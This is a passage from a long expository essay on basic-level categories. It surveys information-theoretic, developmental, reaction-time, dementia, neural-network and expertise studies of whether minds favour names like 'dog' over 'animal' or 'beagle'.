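The theory first succeeded with colour. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, found that colour vocabularies across languages are close to the best possible for their complexity, and that differences in β account for much of the variation between languages. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* repeated the analysis with a new implementation and got the same result, with most languages towards the simpler end of the range.

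The pressure doesn't seem to require a human brain. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on a game in which they had to tell colours apart. The networks developed vocabularies with a balance of complexity and accuracy very similar to that of human languages, which Chaabouni and colleagues attribute to the use of separate words. This somewhat supports the commenter who called the pressures universal.

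Containers are a closer test than colours because, like dogs and chairs, they come in bundles of features. In the 2019 study, Zaslavsky and colleagues used the names that 32 Dutch speakers and 30 French speakers had given to 192 pictures of household containers. On a scale where zero means perfectly efficient, Dutch scored 0.16 and French 0.18. The team compared each language with 10,000 hypothetical versions that kept its pattern of word use but shuffled the containers. These averaged 0.29 for Dutch and 0.31 for French, and none was as efficient as the real language.

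The shuffled versions are not very hard to beat, since shuffling can put a bottle and a cardboard box under one name. Any language that gave similar containers similar names would probably pass. The measure of similarity also came from humans, 65 Dutch speakers who sorted the pictures into piles. The study is good evidence that container names are efficient for people who see containers as the Dutch do, but it doesn't show how a creature with other senses would see them.

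It also contains a small counterexample to the middle view. French has separate words for a *bouteille* and a *flacon*, and the most efficient vocabulary for each language makes a similar distinction. Dutch doesn't divide these containers in the same way, though its speakers' kitchens and bathrooms are presumably much like those of French speakers. *What happens to the basic level in language?* argues that such mismatches are common because words also carry cultural knowledge, whereas basic-level perception exists independently of language. If so, a study of names can miss categories that speakers of both languages see equally well.

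The team chose β separately for each language, taking the value that made the language look most efficient, which was about 1.2 for both. The theory therefore predicts that a language will make good use of whatever complexity it has, but not how much complexity it will have, and that amount determines the level. In the shed example, a β of 1.2 would narrowly favour "furniture" over "chair". The shed is invented, so this is no evidence against the theory, but it shows that the formula predicts little until someone chooses β.

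The team's test on animals used 113 kinds of animal and 757 features that Dutch speakers had listed for them. As β rises from zero, the most efficient vocabulary starts with one word for all animals and adds others. Fish separate first, then a group of worms and insects, and then birds from mammals. In 1984 the anthropologist Cecil Brown compared 144 languages and proposed that words for fish, birds and snakes come first, in any order, followed by words for mammals and for worms and insects. The calculated sequence matches his for fish, but it separates worms and insects too early and lacks a word for snakes. These categories are all life forms, such as "fish", rather than folk genera, such as "trout", so the test doesn't cover the rank that anthropologists regard as basic.

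### Animal, dog or dalmatian

A language needs more than one level of names because what a listener needs to know varies. Graf, Degen and colleagues (2016), in *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?*, tested how speakers choose among the levels. They paired 56 people online. Both partners saw the same three pictures, and one typed a message telling the other which to pick. The target might be a dalmatian, for example, shown with a greyhound and a squirrel, with two animals that weren't dogs, or with two unrelated objects.

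When another dog was present, speakers mostly used the narrow name, "dalmatian". Otherwise they preferred "dog", and they seldom said "animal" even when it would have been enough. In the 1976 naming task, students wrote "table" whether or not they needed a more specific name to distinguish it from the other pictures, but they were writing in a booklet, with no partner who might pick the wrong picture.

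Besides context, the length of the name and the typicality of the object affected which name speakers chose. Speakers used a narrow name less often when it was long compared with the basic one, so they used "chihuahua" less than "pug". They used narrow names more often when the object was a poor example of the basic category. People rated a panda 0.75 out of 1 as a typical bear but 0.98 as a typical panda bear, and speakers tended to call it a "panda bear".

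Graf and colleagues combined these influences in a model of the speaker. Each of the three names gets a score, which is the sum of the logarithm of the probability that a listener would pick the right object, a term for how common the word is, and a term for how short it is. Names with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. After they fitted the three weights, the model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.79 for individual targets and 0.96 for the four kinds of context. The model gives "dog" an advantage because the word is short and common, without any rule that favours the basic level.

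This doesn't explain why "dog" is short and common in the first place. Graf and colleagues leave that open, as Roger Brown had to in 1958. Their model also predicts that people will say "animal" more often than they do, so word length and frequency probably aren't the whole reason for avoiding broad names.

### Languages invented in the laboratory

*Emerging abstractions* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2018) investigated where such words come from by having people invent them. Pairs of players had to refer to eight objects using 16 meaningless words. The objects formed a taxonomy, with shape at the top and finer differences of colour and texture below. In the fine condition, a player always had to distinguish the target from its closest relative, such as another striped circle. In the coarse condition this was never necessary, and a third condition mixed the two.

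Eight words, one for each object, would have worked in every condition. Players in the fine condition averaged 7.6 words, none of which covered two objects, while players in the coarse condition averaged 4.9, about half of them broader. Hawkins and colleagues left out 29 games in which the partners never learned to communicate well, including 39% of the games in the fine condition, so these averages describe successful pairs. Still, the objects were the same in every condition and the researchers assigned pairs at random, so the difference in how broad the words were must come from the task. Players in the mixed condition averaged 7.4 words, almost as many as in the fine condition, so people apparently keep a narrow name even if they need it only half the time.

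Artificial agents can develop names at several levels too. In *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022) gave one neural network an object, such as a red dotted circle, and told it which attributes mattered. A second network had to pick a matching object using only the first one's message. The pair were highly accurate whether the message had to convey "circle" or "red dotted circle". But the researchers made every level equally common and chose to ignore basic-level effects, so the agents had no reason to favour one level and are a fair example of a system with a taxonomy but no basic level.

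*The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2026) reports newer simulations that rewarded short messages and varied whether the speaker could see the objects the listener was choosing from. When the speaker could see them, the agents' language became more efficient and also more ambiguous, because context supplied the information the words left out. People rely on context in the same way when they say "dog" and no other dog is around.

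The task can also change where the boundary between words falls without changing the number of words. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) imagine a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver where the car is heading. If all that matters is keeping straight, the best two words mean "straight" and "veering". If the driver may need the angle for other purposes, it is better to divide the circle of directions in half, for example into "left" and "right". In their experiments, agents learned faster and coped better with new situations when training also rewarded them for conveying meanings in general. Limiting complexity made the agents' languages more like human ones.

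### What the view rules out

A defender of the middle view can explain almost anything. If bats have no category of chairs, the defender can say this is because they have different senses, and if a chatbot has one, because it learned from people. The defender can also attribute any surprising disagreement to a difference in circumstances that nobody had noticed. Rosch and colleagues did something like this when they found that students treated "tree" as basic and attributed this to the students' ignorance of trees, although their explanation at least implied a testable prediction about experts.

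For the view to be capable of failing, a researcher has to specify the relevant circumstances before looking at a mind's categories:

- which features the mind can detect, judging by whether it can tell two stimuli apart rather than by how it sorts them;
- which things it meets, and how often;
- which distinctions make a difference to what it is trying to do, including what its listeners need to know;
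- how much it can store, and what an extra category costs it.

The first three are measurable, at least in principle. Kobrock and colleagues describe an analysis of language and weather records which found that languages with a single word for snow and ice tend to be spoken in warmer countries. Weather is a good circumstance to use because researchers can measure it without studying vocabulary. The fourth is the weak point because researchers have mostly inferred β from the vocabulary it is supposed to explain, and c presents the same difficulty.

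With these circumstances fixed, the view rules out a people who notice green things and round things as easily as we do and have the same uses for them, but speak Hirsch's language, in which "gricular" means green or circular. Such words would be as hard to learn as ours and give a listener less information. The view also rules out two minds that match on all four points but consistently favour different levels. A single program could provide a direct test. If its designers changed only the penalty for storing a category, its preferred level should become broader as the penalty rose, and nothing should keep it above the narrowest level when the penalty was zero.

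## The view that minds work from broad categories to narrow ones

The three views so far all hold that categorisation starts at the basic level. On a fourth view, it starts with broader categories. A mind first distinguishes animals from other things, for example, and only later distinguishes dogs from other animals and terriers from other dogs. This happens slowly as a child learns about the world, and within a fraction of a second whenever an adult looks at something. Proponents of this view accept that adults say "dog" more readily than "animal", but they think this preference is a by-product of how people attach names to what they have learned.

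### Toddlers and toys

In 1988, Jean Mandler and Patricia Bauer objected that the three-year-olds who put two cats together in the 1976 sorting test may only have been distinguishing animals from vehicles. To find out whether a child has a category of dogs, a researcher must test whether the child separates dogs from other animals, such as horses.

Mandler, Bauer and McDonough ran tests of this sort in 1991 with children too young to sort pictures on request. In their task, an experimenter gives a child a mix of two kinds of small toys and records the order in which the child touches them. A child who touches several toys of one kind in a row more often than chance would predict is presumably treating them as alike. According to *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (Macé, Joubert and colleagues, 2009), Mandler's group found that children between 18 and 30 months old had broad categories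 of animals and vehicles but did not clearly distinguish the basic-level categories within them.

Carolyn Mervis, one of the 1976 team, had reached the opposite conclusion with Maria Crisafi in 1982. They used invented objects, so the children could not have learned names for them beforehand. The youngest children, aged two and a half, could match the objects only at the basic level. Older children could also match them at the superordinate level, and the oldest could do so at the subordinate level as well. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mervis and Crisafi's youngest children were about as old as Mandler's oldest, and because whoever invents a set of objects also decides at which level they differ most.

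A more serious objection to Mandler's conclusion is that toddlers may separate toy animals from toy vehicles by their legs and wheels, without having any idea of an animal. David Rakison and George Butterworth tested this in 1998 with toys that included animals on wheels and vehicles with legs, and the younger toddlers tended to group them by legs and wheels. This is good evidence that the children knew less about animals than Mandler supposed. It gives little support to the view that basic-level categories come first, though, because a division into things with legs and things with wheels is still very broad.

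### Animal before bird

In adults, the evidence comes from how quickly people categorise objects. According to the leading account in the 1980s, by Pierre Jolicoeur, Mark Gluck and Stephen Kosslyn, people first match an object to one category, its entry point, and reach all its other categories from there. The entry point is usually the basic level, though people recognise a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird. On this account, someone who sees a dog has to recognise it as a dog before working out that it is an animal.

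In 1996, Simon Thorpe and his colleagues flashed photographs of natural scenes for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond only if there was an animal. *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes* reports that people were right 94% of the time, and that their brain activity differed between trials with and without an animal from about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. That leaves very little time for people to recognise a dog first, which makes it hard to believe that they need to do so before recognising an animal.

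Thorpe's team had tested only one level, so Macé and colleagues used the same method to compare two levels. Participants kept a finger on a pad, saw a photograph for 26 milliseconds, and lifted the finger if it contained the target. In some blocks the target was any animal, and in others it was a bird or a dog. No participant saw the same picture twice, but across the group the same bird and dog pictures appeared at both levels. In the bird and dog blocks, half of the pictures without a target showed other animals. A second experiment varied that proportion.

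| Target | Other animals among the non-targets | Mean reaction time (ms) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal (first group) | – | 394 | 95.8% |
| Bird (first group) | 50% | 434 | 95.6% |
| Animal (second group) | – | 386 | 95.5% |
| Dog (second group) | 50% | 452 | 92.6% |
| Animal (third group) | – | 395 | 94.8% |
| Dog (third group) | 0% | 391 | 96.4% |
| Dog (third group) | 50% | 459 | 92.3% |
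| Dog (third group) | 100% | 478 | 90.1% |

People spotted an animal about 40 milliseconds sooner than a bird and 65 milliseconds sooner than a dog. When they responded wrongly while looking for birds or dogs, the picture nearly always showed another animal. They responded wrongly to bears 38.5% of the time when looking for dogs, but only 6% of the time when looking for birds. When looking for birds, they had more trouble with insects and fish.

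The third group's results show that the extra time goes to telling dogs from other animals. When every animal in the block was a dog, people found dogs as fast as they found animals, presumably because any sign of an animal was enough. Adding other animals slowed them by 68 milliseconds. So the experiment measures the categories "animal" and "dog" less than it measures particular distinctions. People take longer to tell a dog from a bear than from a bush, whichever word is in the instructions.

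This also helps to settle a disagreement about whether people can detect an object before they know what it is. Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher claimed in 2005 that "as soon as you know it is there, you know what it is". Michael Mack and colleagues replied in 2008 that people sometimes do detect an object first. Macé and colleagues point out that when Grill-Spector and Kanwisher asked people to find dogs, the only other animals in the pictures were birds and fish, and that when they asked for guitars, there were no other string instruments. Jeffrey Bowers and Keely Jones found that people could tell dogs from buses as quickly as they could detect an object at all, but needed longer to tell dogs from cats.

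The level at which people recognise a face fastest also depends on the alternatives. People usually recognise a familiar face as a particular person faster than as a human face. D'Lauro, Tanaka and Curran (2008) reproduced this, then reversed it by making the faces in the set more alike.

But the choice of alternatives can't explain everything. In the 1976 recognition experiment, students who saw a chair never had to reject "table", which makes the task resemble the easy dog block. Yet they were 56 milliseconds faster to confirm "chair" than "furniture", while Macé's participants were equally fast with dogs and animals. Macé and colleagues think the difference is due to words. The students in 1976 heard a new name before each picture and had to connect the two. Macé's participants looked for the same thing throughout a block of 96 pictures and never had to think of its name. Macé and colleagues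 say that every study that had found a basic-level advantage involved words to some degree. People in such studies often take 600 milliseconds or more to respond. By then they have had time to see that the animal is a dog, and "dog" is a more familiar word than "animal".

Words can't be the whole explanation either, because people sometimes favour the broad category even when they have to name what they saw. In a study that Macé and colleagues cite, people described photographs shown for between 27 and 500 milliseconds, each followed by a mask that cut off further processing. They needed shorter exposures to reliably report an animal than to report a bird, a dog or a cat. The basic-level advantage seems to depend on both naming the object and having enough time to process the image.

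### Dementia and deadlines

Semantic dementia, a disease that mainly damages the front of the temporal lobes, gradually destroys people's knowledge of what words and objects mean. People with the disease lose narrow categories first. They may lose the ability to tell a kingfisher from other birds, then birds from other animals, and still know an animal when they see one. In *Object categorization*, Rogers and Patterson (2007) replicated the ordinary basic-level advantage in healthy people and found it reversed in four patients with severe semantic dementia.

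An earlier conference poster from the same research, *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, by Rogers, Watling and colleagues, describes the method. Participants saw a word such as "kingfisher", "bird" or "animal" for a second, then a picture, and said whether the two matched. Healthy people were fastest and most accurate with words like "bird". Nine patients did the same task without time pressure. The two with the mildest disease still did best at the basic level, but the six with the most severe disease were reliably worse at "bird" than at "animal". None of the groups had any trouble at the general level.

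Timothy Rogers and his colleagues tested whether healthy people would behave like the patients if they had to hurry. After reading the word, participants heard four evenly spaced beeps and had to respond on the last one. The experimenters set the gap between the picture and the last beep to each person's usual basic-level reaction time, or to 250 or 400 milliseconds less. As the gap shrank, the advantage for "bird" over "animal" disappeared, and at the shortest gap people were reliably better with "animal".

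This result is stronger evidence than most because the researchers predicted it and their rivals had no reason to. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, explain that on Jolicoeur's account the basic-level category always becomes active first, so hurrying people should not change which level has the advantage. The researchers tested few patients, but the deadline experiment didn't depend on them, and Macé's experiments, which used a different task, support the same conclusion.

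### How "bird" overtakes "animal"

The prediction came from a computer model that Rogers and James McClelland described in a 2004 book. The model is a network of simple units that represents each thing as a pattern of activity across many of them. Things with similar properties get similar patterns. We can picture the patterns as points on a map, where birds form one tight cluster, fish form another, and animals as a whole are scattered over a wide region.

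To learn a name, the network has to connect it to the right part of the map. "Bird" is easy because what the network learns from calling a canary a bird carries over to robins and sparrows, which are close by and have the same name. "Canary" is harder because what the network learns also carries over to robins, where the name is wrong. "Animal" is hard because learning it for a canary helps with other birds but helps little with cows and salmon, which are far away on the map. The network therefore learns the basic-level name fastest and activates it most strongly.

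When the network is shown a canary, its pattern of activity takes a little time to settle. It reaches the animal region before the bird cluster, so "animal" becomes active first, but only weakly. Once the pattern gets close to the bird cluster, the activity of "bird" rises steeply and crosses the response threshold before "animal" does. Someone who has to answer before either name crosses the threshold must guess the more active one, which early on is "animal".

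The same map explains the effects of dementia. If brain damage shifts the canary's pattern slightly, the pattern may land among those for robins, where "bird" is still correct but "canary" is not. A larger shift may move the pattern out of the bird cluster, leaving only "animal" correct.

Close and Pothos think this explanation may assume more than it needs to. They used an existing model of how people group things without instruction, which has no neurons or names in it. The model starts with a list of statements of the form "these two things are more alike than those two" and counts the bits needed to write it down. Sorting the things into categories shortens the list, because two things in the same category should be more alike than two things in different categories, although any exceptions have to be added back. The better the categories, the more bits they save. Close and Pothos report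 that this model also predicts the usual basic-level advantage and both of its reversals. If so, the reversals are not good evidence for the details of Rogers and McClelland's network, and what matters is how similar the things are.

Either way, the mind doesn't have to mark one level as basic. In the network, the basic level has an advantage because its categories form tight, well-separated clusters, much like the bundles of features that Rosch and colleagues described, and because the network has to name them.

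### Why a network learns broad distinctions first

Rogers and McClelland also trained their network from scratch to predict the properties of plants and animals. Its representations separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains this order using a network simple enough to solve exactly and a small table of items and features much like this one.

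| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks such a table into components. Here one component holds what all four items have in common, and the other three distinguish animals from plants, canary from salmon, and oak from rose. Each component has a number, its singular value, that measures how much of the table the component accounts for.

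For a table as regular as this we can find the singular values by counting shared features. The canary has three features. It shares two of them with the salmon and one with each of the plants. For the distinction between animals and plants, we add up what the canary shares with the animals, including itself, and subtract what it shares with the plants: (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3. For the distinction between canary and salmon, we get 3 − 2 = 1, and the same goes for oak and rose. The singular values are the square roots of these numbers, so they are 1.73 for animals against plants and 1 for each of the narrower distinctions. (The component that all four share has a singular value of √7, or 2.65.)

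The network has two layers of connections, one from the items to a set of hidden units and one from the hidden units to the features. It begins knowing almost nothing, with very weak connections, and after each example it adjusts them slightly to reduce its error. Saxe and colleagues showed that the strength a with which the network has learned a distinction then grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

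where s is the singular value and τ sets the unit of time. A distinction has to pass through both layers, and each layer can improve only as fast as the other allows, which is why the growth depends on a itself. While a is tiny it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to s, so a small difference in s makes a large difference to which distinction gets going first. If a starts at some tiny value ε, learning takes about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε). In the example, the network needs only about 60% as long to separate animals from plants as to separate the canary from the salmon.

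A network with one layer of connections learns broad and narrow distinctions at almost the same time. Its equation is τ db/dt = s − b, so in each unit of time it closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between b and s, whatever the size of s. It learns from the same table as the deeper network and ends up with the same knowledge, but without learning the broad distinctions first.

The deeper network also makes temporary mistakes as it learns. Suppose it has learned to separate animals from plants but can't yet distinguish a canary from a salmon. Half of the animals in the table fly, so it gives the salmon a value of 0.5 for flying. This falls to zero when it learns the narrower distinction. Children also believe things that nobody has taught them, such as that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with one layer never makes errors that appear and then disappear.

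### Furniture before chairs

On this theory, the network would learn to separate furniture from tools first in the shed from the earlier calculations, although category utility picks out "chair" as the best category. Each of the eight things in the shed has five features. A chair shares four with the other chair, one with each lamp, and none with the tools. The number is therefore 5 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 11 for furniture against tools, (5 + 4) − (1 + 1) = 7 for chairs against lamps, and 5 − 4 = 1 for one chair against the other.

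Saxe and colleagues found that this holds for any ordinary taxonomy in which things become steadily less alike as the categories get broader. The middle level comes first only if the categories within a broad one are opposites, not merely different. If a chair's similarity to each lamp were x instead of 1, the broad distinction would score 9 + 2x and the middle one 9 − 2x, so the middle one would come first only if x were negative. That would happen if lamps mostly lacked the features that chairs had and the absence of a feature counted as much as its presence.

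They don't think this conflicts with the naming experiments, because the basic-level advantage generally appears when people name things, and at a later age than the broad distinctions infants make. They also accept that people may hear some names more often than others. But they point out that basic-level categories often come first even in experiments with invented objects, where people meet all the names equally often. Their theory needs something like the opposites to explain this, whereas Rogers and McClelland's account of names explains it directly.

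The mathematics also depends on some large simplifications. The network is linear, so it can't learn anything that depends on a combination of features. Saxe and colleagues also assume that the items arrive as unrelated inputs, so a canary's input is no more similar to a robin's than to an oak's. In vision, a canary and a robin do produce similar inputs, and a mind that starts with useful similarities might learn some narrow distinctions early.

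### The reply from defenders of the basic level

Rosch and colleagues defined the basic level as the level at which categories carry the most information. A defender can say that this definition concerns which categories people think and talk with, and that how quickly people lift a finger has little bearing on that. Someone who knows only that there is an animal on the lawn doesn't know whether to call it over, run away or feed it, so it is worth waiting another 65 milliseconds to find out that it is a dog.

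It is also unclear whether people who lift a finger that fast have fully recognised an animal. They might be guessing from the general look of the scene, since animals are more common in fields than in kitchens. Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, tested this by having people respond with eye movements, which are quicker than finger movements. They found that people detect the animal before they can tell what kind of scene it is in, so they can't be guessing from the scene. But people could still be reacting to an eye, a mouth or a leg. Macé and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the early representation of an animal consists of, and that it may be only a set of such features.

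Animals may also be a special case. People notice changes to animals in a scene faster than changes to vehicles or buildings, perhaps because animals mattered to their ancestors. Macé and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because other experiments found that people detect vehicles just as fast. People can also tell natural scenes from man-made ones before they can tell sea from mountains. But as of 2009 nobody had run the full comparison for manufactured things. Furniture is the obvious place to look for an exception, because it has only a single shared movement and no average shape.

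The defenders have a good reply, but it requires them to give up part of the original position. Rosch and colleagues had suggested that people first identify a thing as a chair and then infer that it is furniture. For animals, at least, that order now looks wrong. The defenders can still claim that people prefer basic-level categories once they have had time to look, particularly when they speak.

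### What other minds might share

Different minds may share an order of learning more easily than a favourite level. A broad distinction usually rests on many features, so a mind that misses some of them, or notices extra ones, can still find it. Saxe and colleagues give an example in which the canary and the rose are both brightly coloured. If we add this feature to the table, the number for the distinction between animals and plants stays at exactly 3, but the narrower distinctions change. One now separates the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak, and the other groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. A creature that saw colours and one that didn't would therefore agree about animals and plants but disagree about where the salmon belongs in the narrower distinctions, even though the salmon's own features are the same for both.

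Two minds would share this broad-to-narrow order only if they learned in similar ways. A mind built like the one-layer network would have no particular order to share. The strength of the initial connections also matters. Saxe and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained on the same items. Networks that both began with very weak connections came to treat the same items as similar internally, even though their individual units behaved quite differently. Networks that both began with strong random connections learned to give the same answers, but their internal similarities did not match. Human and monkey brains match in which objects they treat as similar, which suggests that both are more like the first pair, though Saxe and colleagues call this speculative.

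Even for minds that learn from broad to narrow, "broad" depends on what they meet. A dog that grew up in a kennel and saw nothing but other dogs would have no use for a distinction between animals and plants, and its first might be between puppies and adults. A category can also be too rare to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues calculated this for a category with Kₒ members and K_f typical features, hidden among Nₒ objects and N_f features. Each typical feature occurs with probability p in members of the category, and features occur elsewhere with probability q. The network can find the category only if

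(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1

Suppose the first factor, which measures how clearly the features stand out, is 1. Among 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, a category with 40 members and 40 typical features scores 1.26, so the network can learn it. If only ten of those members were among the 1,000 objects, the score would be 0.32, and the network could not distinguish the category from noise.

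Nothing in this theory implies that a mind would stop at a particular level of category. With enough time and examples, the network learns to separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose, and the broad distinctions it learned earlier remain as strong as ever. A mind like this could learn the category "bird" without ever preferring it to broader or narrower ones. In Rogers and McClelland's account, the preference appears only when the mind also has to learn what birds are called.

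## Whether experts and other cultures share the basic level

If the structure of the world alone set the basic level, a dog breeder and an office worker would favour the same category for a beagle, and a forest farmer and a city student would favour the same one for an oak. Comparing such people tests this prediction, because the people differ while the animals and trees stay the same.

The first hint that the prediction might fail came by chance. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) recount in *Object Categories and Expertise* that one participant in the 1976 experiments was an airplane mechanic, whose answers about airplanes were very different from everyone else's. Since a single case was weak evidence, they set out to study experts properly.

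### Dog experts and bird experts

Tanaka and Taylor recruited dog experts and birdwatchers from local clubs, 12 of each for every experiment. All had at least ten years' experience and nobody was an expert in both fields, so every participant could be tested as an expert in one field and a novice in the other. General differences in intelligence or patience therefore can't explain the results.

In the first experiment, participants had two minutes per name to list features of animals, dogs, birds, four common dog breeds and four common kinds of bird. A feature counted as new only if the same person had not already listed it for a broader category. Judges then picked out the features that described behaviour, parts, or colour and size. The table shows the sum of the averages for these three types.

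| Animals and who listed them | New features of "dog" or "bird" | New features per breed or kind of bird |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, by dog experts | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Dogs, by bird experts | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Birds, by bird experts | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Birds, by dog experts | 8.2 | 5.9 |

Experts listed about two more features than novices for each breed of dog or kind of bird, but no more for dogs or birds in general. The extra features were useful for telling the kinds apart. About three quarters of the features that experts listed for these narrow categories applied to only one of the four categories, the same proportion as for novices.

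Birdwatchers listed more behaviours for each kind of bird than novices did, such as where it lives and how it feeds. Dog experts listed hardly any more behaviours than novices, but they listed more parts, colours and sizes. At the narrow level, 78% of the parts listed came with a description, as in "floppy ears", compared with 14% at the basic level. This fits Tversky and Hemenway's account, in which having ears helps to make something a dog and the shape of the ears helps to make it a beagle.

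In the second experiment, participants named pictures aloud as quickly as they could, with eight pictures of dogs and birds scattered among 78 of other things. Experts used the narrow name 57% of the time in their own field and 21% of the time in the other. Birdwatchers gave names like "robin" for 74% of the birds, while dog experts gave the breed for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor think this is because birdwatching consists largely of identifying species at a glance, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures. Tanaka and Taylor later asked participants for the narrow names and left out the few pictures they could not name, so ignorance doesn't explain why people said "bird" outside their field.

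In the third experiment, participants read a name, saw a picture two and a half seconds later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The table gives the average time for correct "yes" answers, in milliseconds.

| Participants and pictures | Narrow name (beagle, robin) | Basic name (dog, bird) | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
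| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

The two groups together averaged about 622 milliseconds for narrow names and 623 for basic ones in their own field. Outside it, they took 90 milliseconds longer for narrow names than for basic ones.

Wrong narrow names were fairly easy to rule out because they referred to kinds that looked clearly different from the one pictured, and participants had seen a list of all 16 kinds beforehand. A dog expert never had to tell a collie from a sheltie, which would probably have taken longer. But novices had the same easy alternatives and still needed the extra 90 milliseconds, so the experts' knowledge made a difference.

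### Whether the basic level moved

Experts recognised narrow categories such as "beagle" as quickly as basic ones such as "dog", with no loss of speed on the basic ones. Dog experts recognised a dog as a dog much faster than they recognised a bird as a bird. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that their basic level had moved from "dog" down to "beagle", since they should then have become slower at recognising dogs as dogs, as people are with "animal".

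Tanaka and Taylor also deny that the experts had acquired a second basic level. Of the four definitions they count in the 1976 paper, three refer to the *broadest* category whose members share a shape or a way of using them. Dogs still share a shape after someone learns to tell them apart, so by these definitions "dog" is basic for everyone. The fourth relies on feature lists, where the experts' narrow categories matched "dog" and "bird". But psychologists also call a level basic because people prefer to use its names and recognise things fastest at that level. Judged by names, the birdwatchers' preferred level had changed. The two sorts of definition had seemed equivalent only because psychologists had mostly tested novices from a single culture.

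Kathy Johnson and Carolyn Mervis, a member of the 1976 team, found a similar result with songbird experts in 1997. As expertise grew, narrower categories gained the advantages of basic-level categories, but the original basic level kept those advantages too.

None of this shows that knowledge caused the change, since people who already notice small differences may be more likely to take up birdwatching. *The training and transfer of real-world perceptual expertise* partly addresses this with an experiment in which participants learned to classify owls and wading birds either by species, such as screech owl, or only by family, such as owl. They had equal practice with both groups of birds, but training by species improved their ability to distinguish new pictures and even new species more than training by family did. Having to tell owls apart therefore matters more than seeing a lot of them.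 However, the experiment measured how well people distinguish birds, not which level they prefer.

Expertise can also be very narrow. Tanaka and Taylor suspect that someone who owns a collie calls a collie "a collie" but any other dog "a dog". If so, one person can favour different levels within the same taxonomy, depending on which members they have lived with.

### Children who learn "oak" before "tree"

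The anthropologist Brian Stross reported in 1973 that Tzeltal children in Mexico learn plant names as specific as "oak" before they learn broader ones. In 1978 Janet Dougherty used comparisons of children in different societies to argue that the basic level for living things is not fixed. On her account, people who depend on plants identify them by folk genus, such as oak. As a society loses contact with nature, its members forget the narrower distinctions and the basic level rises to the life form, such as tree.

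This would explain why Rosch's city students treated tree, fish and bird as basic. But Tzeltal parents presumably name plants for their children at the level they find useful, so Roger Brown's warning about children's first words applies here too.

### Guessing about an unknown disease

A plant-naming test will favour people who know plants. Coley, Medin and Atran (1997), in *Does rank have its privilege?*, used a task in which nobody could know the answer. They compared American undergraduates with 15 Itza' Maya, aged 54 to 80, from the Guatemalan rainforest. The undergraduates had far less experience of wild plants and animals.

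*Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes the method. Each question went up one step in a taxonomy, such as from red oak to oak, oak to tree, or tree to plant. The researchers told the students, for example, that all trout have a certain enzyme, and asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how likely it was that all fish have it. They told the Itza' that all green agoutis can catch an unfamiliar disease, and asked whether all other agoutis can catch it too.

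The task relies on the 1976 definition of a basic-level category as the broadest one whose members have a great deal in common. If that definition is right, people should be willing to generalise up to that level and much less willing to go beyond it. On Dougherty's account, the Itza' should become doubtful at the step from oak to tree, and the students only at the step from tree to plant.

Both groups generalised readily to the folk genus, such as oak, but were much less confident about generalising to the life form, such as tree. The researchers had expected this of the Itza' but not of the Americans.

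The same team found a similar pattern with 12 Itza' and 21 students from Michigan (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997, *Generic Species and Basic Levels*). Many questions skipped ranks, so people had to generalise from red squirrels to all mammals, for example. The team then calculated how much of the variation in people's answers depended on where the conclusion fell in the taxonomy.

| Break between | Itza' | Michigan students |
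|---|---|---|
| Kingdom and life form (plant and tree) | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Life form and folk genus (tree and oak) | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| Folk genus and narrower kinds (oak and red oak) | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The middle break matters most for both groups, but the smaller figures differ between them as Dougherty would have expected. The students gave some weight to life forms. When they learned something about one species of fish, they extended it to all fish 39% of the time and to all animals only 4% of the time. The Itza', who have tended forest trees for centuries, paid more attention than the students to the narrower kinds, especially of trees. They were also unusually willing to generalise to all fish, probably because they believe that water carries disease. So the result depends partly on which property people think they are generalising, and a question about colour or taste might have produced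 a different pattern.

The contrast between naming and inference also draws on results from different groups of people. Rosch's Berkeley students treated "tree" as basic, but nobody had given the Itza' the 1976 tasks when these studies appeared. Coley and colleagues acknowledged that they were only presuming the Itza' would favour the folk genus in those tasks.

### What the students could not have seen

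Coley and colleagues explain why students who know little about oaks expect them to have so much in common by distinguishing between knowledge and expectation. The students knew more about trees in general than about oaks, but they expected oaks to share properties that the students themselves had never heard of.

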